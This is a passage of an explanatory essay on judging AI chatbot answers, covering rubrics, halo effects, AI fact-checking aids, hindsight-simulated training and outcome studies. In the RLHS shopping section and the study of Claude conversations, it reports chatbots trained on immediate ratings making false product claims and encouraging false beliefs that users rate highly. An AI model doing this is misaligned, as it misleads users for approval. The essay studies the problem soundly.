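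Some of the extra agreement may come from training, because raters practised the labels on three conversations with feedback and had to pass a test. The students' ratings are also an imperfect target, since they measure satisfaction rather than fit. Breaches of common sense strongly predicted low ratings from the students, but whether the chatbot handled facts correctly barely predicted them. Perhaps the students noticed absurd remarks and missed wrong dates. If so, a label for factual errors is useful because it records errors that the overall rating misses.

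The chatbots in this study are older than ChatGPT, but raters also agree well on narrow questions about recent models. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters decided whether a response contained one specified violation and gave the same answer for 88.9% of 90 items (a kappa of 0.76).

Labelling costs more because it takes longer. Raters took a median of 15.2 minutes to label a conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes to give an overall score and 4.4 to make a comparison. A company could buy about five overall scores for the price of one fully labelled conversation.

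### Criteria written for one case

ABC-Eval's labels have to suit any conversation, so none of them can cover whether a reply to a tenant mentioned the court. A case-specific rubric can include that check. The best-known example of such a rubric is HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, in which 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

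Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a response shouldn't do. The AI model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a response meets, and the response's score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total. One of the test's seven themes is context-seeking, or recognizing that an important fact is missing and asking for it. Physicians can assign points to this. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) described models' context-seeking as still unreliable.

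Physicians often disagreed about whether a response had met a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by as much as the 22.5% figure suggests. They disagreed most often about context-seeking, at 30%.

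Strict and lenient physicians accounted for little of this, so removing the harshest ones would barely help. Missing information had a clearer effect:

| What the conversation was like | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No notable uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Facts missing or wording ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians could evidently agree on how to handle a medical question with no settled answer, but they had more trouble agreeing when they didn't know the patient's situation, which is another reason to give raters context. But the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest seems to depend on the particular response and criterion.

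### How rubrics go wrong

Physicians who know the right treatment can still write bad criteria. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 1,135 criteria for conversations between clinicians and chatbots. Some criteria bundle several requirements. A response that includes one of five items earns full points if the criterion requires "at least one of" them, while a response that includes four earns nothing if it requires "all of" them. The researchers split these bundles into separate items and had the same AI grader mark the same responses again. Scores in the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 points, although the ranking of six models stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that the physicians may have bundled some requirements on purpose.

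A rubric can also leave something out. In 89% of the conversations, at least three of five AI judges thought the rubric lacked a requirement implied by the user's request. The judges often disagreed about which rubrics had which faults, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

Mistaken criteria seem to be less common. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers test medical AI, compared the same 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. About 150 had no medical content. Of the remaining 985, the guidelines supported 881, didn't mention 67 and contradicted 28. An AI system did most of the checking, and the researchers verified its work by hand.

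A rubric can contain the right criteria but assign them the wrong points. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential requirements. A response could then fail at what mattered most and still score well. However, the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was an AI model playing five characters. The finding shows that the model and the human experts disagreed about priorities, and the experts may have been right.

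Good rubrics take a long time to write. Physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours on each case in the Chinese medical test that Zheng and colleagues built. Companies therefore have a strong reason to let AI models write the criteria, but *RubricBench* (2026) found that 17.9% of the criteria in AI-written rubrics were largely unnecessary, compared with 10.1% in human ones. When an instruction was impossible to follow, the human rubric required the response to acknowledge this, while the AI-written one checked for particular software libraries. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found AI-written criteria too generic, and found that AI judges were best at separating good responses from bad ones when they had human-written criteria for the specific question.

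### A rubric for the tenant

A housing adviser might write these criteria for the tenant's question:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against leaving before checking whether the landlord can require it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks where the tenant lives or what notice the landlord gave | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Names a place to get housing advice before Friday | 3 | 0 | 0 |
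| Gives practical help with moving | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that the week is stressful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to move out without asking whether the tenant has to | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15 possible** | **−2** | **9** |

Under HealthBench's scoring method, response B gets 9/15, or 60%, and response A gets −13%. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, suggests a way to check a rubric like this one. The rubric's writer imagines a response that makes the mistake people are most likely to make, and if that response passes, the rubric is too easy. Response A makes that mistake and fails this rubric.

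The points matter as much as the criteria. If the adviser had dropped the penalty and given every other criterion one point, each response would have scored 2 out of 5. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which someone asks how to get to campus. One answer gives two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. Each meets two of four criteria, so either can win depending on how many points each criterion carries. A rubric moves this decision from the rater to whoever sets the points, which is an improvement only if that person understands the user's problem better than the rater does.

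### A halo on every item

Dividing a judgement doesn't remove the halo effect if the parts are still matters of impression. Suppose the company had asked for marks out of five on broad qualities instead. The first two columns of marks are the ones each response deserves, and the last comes from a rater who was charmed by response A and gave it one extra mark for everything:

| Quality | Response A | Response B | Response A with the halo |
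|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the tenant's problem | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Protects the tenant from harm | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives useful next steps | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Explains things clearly | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supports the tenant | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **11** | **13** | **16** |

Response B should win by two marks, but response A wins by three. None of the inflated marks looks unreasonable on its own, so a supervisor would have trouble spotting the problem. Rating more qualities wouldn't reduce the halo effect, because with ten of them response A would gain ten extra marks and its average would still rise by one.

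Ratings in MultiPref, a public collection of human comparisons, fit this pattern. Pan and colleagues looked at cases where a rater scored one response higher on at least one quality and lower on none. The rater preferred the other response overall only 0.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced that rater's quality scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. This may be because raters have honest and consistent differences of opinion about each quality, or because each rater forms one impression and gives scores to match. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a rater's separate scores are poor independent support for the same rater's overall choice.

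The adviser's rubric leaves less room for a halo effect because response A either asks where the tenant lives or doesn't, so a rater can't give it an extra mark for asking. Response B leads by 11 points and no criterion is worth more than 5, so a rater would have to get at least three criteria wrong to reverse the result. A company can make a reversal even harder by having raters copy out the sentence that meets each criterion.

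Yes-or-no questions don't help much unless raters can see the answer in the text. The crowdworkers who reported extra factual errors in responses to the wrong prompt were answering yes-or-no questions.

### Help with checking

If response B had added that the landlord must give two months' notice, the rater would have to check the law, and a tool might help with that.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested such tools at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers, who could search the web, judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' responses was accurate. The researchers also built an AI checker that broke a sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

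On 280 sentences, the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. There it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict on the other sentences and gave these 280 to people:

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One unaided crowdworker, on average | 75.1% |
| The majority of several unaided crowdworkers | 80.6% |
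| The AI checker alone | 87.7% |
| The AI checker, with unaided crowdworkers on the 280 | 89.3% |
| The AI checker, with crowdworkers who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% |

The tool's search results and quotations helped crowdworkers when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When the tool also showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. Always copying the AI would have given the right answer on 60.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided crowdworkers.

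As the crowdworkers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the tools that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A company would need to keep testing its tool on experienced raters, since a trial with newcomers could make it look better than it is. The study covered only single sentences, and a rater with two long responses has far more to check. Newer AI checkers are probably more accurate than this one, which would leave people with fewer but harder sentences to judge.

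Unlike a fact-checker, an AI-written critique points out possible flaws and leaves the rater to decide whether they are real. Jain and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier research. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In a study of disinformation, written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. Having people record their own answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce this blind trust and is easy to add to a rating task.

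Critiques could be more useful than fact-checking for response A, because its mistake is an unstated assumption. An AI critic could state the assumption as a claim, and a checker would then find nothing in the tenant's message to support it.

### What a list can miss

A reply can meet every criterion and still fail as a whole because it is badly organized, repetitive or too long for a frightened person to read. For the tenant, a response C could score 15 out of 15 with sympathy, two questions, moving tips and six advice lines, but leave the warning not to leave yet until the ninth paragraph. Critics say rubrics reward this kind of box-ticking, and that a model trained on them will learn to mention everything.

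The Chinese medical test gives the critics some support. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians mark the answers against the rubrics. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI models in the main test met between 40% and 52%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an AI judge marked the models' answers and the models answered the full set of cases. The physicians probably scored low partly because they left out things patients needed and partly because the rubrics required things a good physician would leave out.

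Longer responses also have more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, much as style control adjusts leaderboard votes. The adjustment would lower response C's score without moving the warning to the top.

A total can also hide a single serious omission. Zheng and colleagues try to prevent this by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten criteria. But every criterion in their test counts equally, so a response could meet twenty and still miss the one that keeps the patient safe. They acknowledge this and plan to add weights and penalties. Another solution is to make a few criteria compulsory, as *KWBench* does.

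The best answer to the objection is to keep an overall score beside the list, as Finch and colleagues recommend for chatbots. They found that a single rating of the whole conversation may be the cheapest and most robust measure of overall quality, and that the labels are better for locating particular strengths and weaknesses. The company shouldn't average the two, because polish would then affect the total again. It can instead look at responses where the two scores differ. A low list score and a high overall score for response A may mean that its tone swayed the rater. If response C gets full points on the list but a poor overall score, the list is probably missing something.

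One person should fill in the list and another should give the overall score, so that one person's impression can't shape both. The company then needs a third person only when the two disagree. That person might notice that the warning in response C comes too late and add a criterion that it must appear in the first two sentences.

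## Judging a response by what happened next

Even a careful rubric covers only what its writer expects to help. A stronger test of fit is whether people who used a response did better than they would have otherwise. One bad result doesn't show that a response was a poor fit, because good advice can end badly. But if many people in similar situations do worse after one response than after another, the first probably fits them less well, however pleasant it is to read.

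Researchers can collect three kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse:

| Evidence | Example for the tenant | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the time | Five stars on Tuesday, just after reading | What the tenant expects to happen |
| Hindsight rating | Two stars a month later | What happened, as far as the tenant knows |
| Measured outcome | Whether the tenant gave up a home they could have kept | What someone chose to measure |

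A rating given in hindsight is still an opinion. For example, a tenant who moved out and never learned that they could have stayed may give response A five stars both times.

### A rating contains a forecast

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot recommends one. The shopper can't yet know whether the advice is good, so they rate it by how well they expect the purchase to turn out. Most of what they know about the television comes from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the shopper more hopeful, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS*.

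Suppose the right television is worth 1 to the shopper and the wrong one −1. A shopper who thinks a set has a 50% chance of being right expects a value of 0. If the chatbot falsely states that the set has 8K, the shopper's estimate might rise to 95%, and the expected value to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. Training on ratings based on that expected value rewards the false statement, even though the real value is −1.

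Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages. The foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit expected under a separate source's beliefs, which the conversation can't change. Both values use the person's own preferences rather than a researcher's, but the response being rated can't influence the forecast used for the hindsight value.

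Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulated them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works like this:

1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbots of two shops. Each chatbot can see details of the products that the shopper can't.
2. The shopper decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A simulator shows the shopper whether the purchase met their requirement.
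4. The shopper chooses the shop with the better service, and this choice becomes training data.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. An AI model, Llama 3.1, played both the shopper and the simulator. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

In one test, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the product details didn't specify its resolution. The version trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K.

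### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, read its prepared answers and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and then buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

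The researchers also calculated each participant's actual benefit. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the time (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
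| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was much more useful. The first chatbot's benefit was negative, so the people it advised would on average have done better to buy nothing.

The study's design accounts for part of the fall in that chatbot's hindsight rating, since people who have just learned that they bought the wrong television are bound to be less pleased. The difference in actual benefit is stronger evidence, because participants made their decisions before they learned whether they had chosen well. But they didn't spend their own money or receive a television. The human study also had no group using the chatbot as it was before training, so it can't show how much immediate feedback harmed the advice and how much hindsight improved it. In the simulations, shoppers' benefit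 fell as training on immediate feedback went on, while their satisfaction rose.

### When the simulated future is wrong

Hindsight from a simulator is useful only if the simulator is roughly right. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large model that simulated consequences with the chatbot's own smaller model, which was less accurate. These results are for Llama 2, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

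| Feedback in training | Simulated satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The weaker simulator still worked fairly well, but outcomes in a shop are easy to predict because they depend mostly on whether a product has one feature. Simulating the outcome for the tenant would require knowing the local law, what the landlord would do next and whether the tenant would follow the advice.

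The researchers argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's beliefs, because its responses can't influence them. This removes the reward for persuasion, but the beliefs can still be wrong. Suppose a simulator predicts that nine in ten tenants with a deadline will have to leave, when the real figure is four in ten. Response A would look good in 90% of the simulated futures, and training would favour it even though the chatbot did nothing to cause the error.

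An accurate account of what happened next can also leave out what matters. In one case, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, which the shopper bought. Its racks were adjustable, so the hindsight was reassuring, but the shopper never learned about the cheaper model and scored 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which covers only the chosen product. They also tested hindsight that revealed all the relevant information, but outside a simulation nobody has a complete list of what else could have happened.

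The simulated shopper has to behave like a real one too. In ten scenarios, it always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few for much confidence, because a simulated shopper that agreed with the majority in only 80% of all scenarios would still match it in all ten about a tenth of the time.

Some simulators use equations rather than an AI model's guesses. MIT Sloan describes research on financial advice that used a model of how people's incomes, jobs, investments and taxes change over their lives. A thousand adults wrote prompts asking GPT-5.2, GPT 5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash about spending and investing. The researchers then simulated what would happen to people aged 22 to 89 who kept following the advice. Other economists can inspect and dispute the assumptions in such a model, but it would be much harder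 to write equations for how a landlord will react to a letter.

### Medical decisions

Real users can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that can answer correctly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different AI model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

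Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but less well when a participant described it:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
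| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their own answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Each of the four groups chose the right course of action roughly 43% of the time.

Much of the loss happened after the models responded, when participants made their decisions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. A doctor rating the transcripts might give credit for a correct diagnosis that the participant never used.

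Some information also never reached the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

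Despite these results, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. The other two chatbot groups weren't, so the effect doesn't hold for all chatbots, but it shows that people can think better of a tool that hasn't improved their decisions. The study measured decisions about imagined illnesses, not health outcomes, and used models from 2024.

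Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, but their success in a given scenario did not predict people's success in it. RLHS could have the same problem, because it also has to predict what a user will do with a response. For example, a simulated tenant would probably explain their tenancy more clearly than a frightened real one.

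### Following advice and feeling better

Doctors can agree on the answer to a medical scenario, but career or relationship advice usually has no agreed answer, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measured how people felt afterwards. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

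By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People who followed the advice said it had made them feel better, rating this about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. Their well-being had also improved more. A company with only these figures might conclude that its advice was working.

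People in the control group who followed advice about their hobbies reported as large a benefit as people who followed advice about a personal issue, so it would be a mistake to credit the personal advice for the benefit. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. Overall, those who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, and no better or worse at the follow-up.

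The control group had also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt happier just after discussing emotional topics with a chatbot than after writing about them in a journal. The two results don't conflict, because the studies made different comparisons and measured people at different times. General well-being is also a rough measure of how good advice is. Someone who follows advice to see a doctor about a mole may gain a great deal without scoring higher on a mood questionnaire.

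Ratings can also change as people keep using a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 people talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions tried to build a personal relationship and others avoided it. Participants initially rated the relationship-building versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. They never found these versions more helpful, and after a month participants' emotional and social health was no better. A company that collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy these versions later.

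Repeated use also matters when the chatbot isn't meant to be a friend. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial of chatbot relationship advice with 992 people. Changes in how useful people found the chatbot had more to do with repeated use than with whether it had information about them.

Users sometimes report a bad outcome without anyone asking. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or decisions. Conversations with these signs received thumbs-up ratings more often than others. Approval was lower when users had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". But the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Most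 users who had acted on a false belief that the chatbot had encouraged still held that belief.

### What programmers liked and what made them faster

Outcomes are easier to measure in programming, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and researchers can time the work. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI. The others each used one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

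The researchers compared task times with two signs of preference, the share of typed-in suggestions that programmers accepted and how helpful they rated the model afterwards. The table combines both kinds of assistance for time and helpfulness:

| Model family | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.1 |
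| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.2 |

Programmers liked CodeLlama-34b least, although they apparently worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama model. The evidence is clearest for the chat versions, where they were about 23% faster with the larger model. Judging by their comments, they disliked it because its suggestions often ignored the surrounding code and its chat replies were slow, taking about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'.

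Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences didn't track performance. The evidence is thin because each version had only about 25 to 35 users, and only GPT-3.5's time saving over no AI was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 was also the favourite and the fastest of these three, so preferences did pick out the fastest version. A programmer may also reasonably prefer a tool that takes a minute longer but is less irritating.

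The study also suggests an easy compromise between a rating and an outcome. The researchers checked whether accepted code was still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which agrees with the task times. Checking within a minute was apparently enough to correct the ranking based on acceptance alone.

### Luck, delay and benefits that leave no trace

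The results of most advice take longer than a minute to appear, and they depend partly on luck. Suppose 30% of tenants who read response A give up a home they could have kept, compared with 25% of those who read response B. A trial would need about 1,250 tenants per response for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, whereas about 200 votes would be enough to detect that raters prefer one response 60% of the time. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

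Luck also makes individual hindsight ratings unfair. A pharmacist's warning about ibuprofen is right even if the user ignored it and came to no harm. Simulation can reduce the effect of luck by running the same response through hundreds of possible futures and averaging the results, while a real user experiences only one.

Some benefits don't show up in any outcome a researcher could reasonably record. The widow who wrote about her husband's heart attack may have felt less alone for an evening, which was what she needed, but that might not change her well-being score three weeks later. A company that counted only measurable outcomes would undervalue such responses, just as immediate ratings overvalue false hope.

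### Using outcomes to check raters

Measuring outcomes is too slow and expensive to replace ratings, but a company could measure a small set to find out which rating method to trust. Suppose it has run trials on 200 pairs of responses, randomly assigning users to receive one response or the other, and knows which response in each pair did more good on average. It then shows the same pairs to raters who haven't seen the results. Some choose by general impression, while others see the user's circumstances and fill in a rubric. If the first group picks the more beneficial response 54% of the time and the second 65%, the company should use the second method for the millions of responses whose outcomes it doesn't measure.

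Neither figure needs to be close to 100%. Because of luck, the trials might identify the truly better response in only 80% of pairs. Perfect raters would then agree with the trials 80% of the time, and raters who are right about 75% of pairs would agree 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20). Luck makes every protocol look worse, but it doesn't favour one over another.

Companies could use the same pairs to test individual raters, who are now judged mostly by how often they agree with their colleagues. With 200 pairs, each rater's result has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to identify the worst raters but too large to rank the good ones.

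If some pairs differ only in length, the results could also help the company decide how much style control should reduce the advantage of long responses.

A protocol that passes this check can fail it later. In the shopping study, participants' first ratings were related to their actual benefit when they used the chatbot trained with hindsight. The researchers found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The question and the scale were the same, but training on immediate feedback had rewarded false hope. A company would have to repeat the check with new pairs after each round of training.

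### The tenant a month later

Suppose the tenant agreed to a follow-up. A month after the Friday deadline, a researcher could record:

- which response the tenant read, and how they rated it at the time
- whether they left by Friday, and whether a housing adviser who has seen the papers thinks they had to
- whether they sought advice or contacted the court, and when
- where they live now, and what the move and any new rent have cost
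- how they rate the response now, once before and once after hearing the adviser's opinion

The last two ratings could differ a great deal if the adviser explains that the landlord had no right to insist on Friday.

What happened to one tenant can't show which response was better, because nobody knows what would have happened if that tenant had read the other response. A tenant who read response A may have found a cheaper flat by luck. Another may have followed response B, discovered a valid court order on Thursday and had to leave without packing.

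A researcher who randomly assigned the two responses to many tenants could estimate how many unnecessary moves each one causes. But the comparison couldn't show whether response A's sympathy or its missing question was responsible for any difference, because the two responses differ in both. A company also shouldn't give response A to real tenants at random once housing advisers have warned that it could lead them to lose their homes. The company could instead compare response B with a version of B that adds the sentence about Saturday night, or one that names an advice service.

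Even then, the tenants who lost most would be the hardest to reach. Suppose 20 of 100 tenants who read one response give up a home unnecessarily, compared with 10 of 100 who read the other. If half of the tenants who gave up their homes never answer the follow-up and everyone else does, the recorded rates are 11% and 5%, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 6. Court records could fill in some of the missing cases, but not those of tenants who moved out before their landlord went to court.
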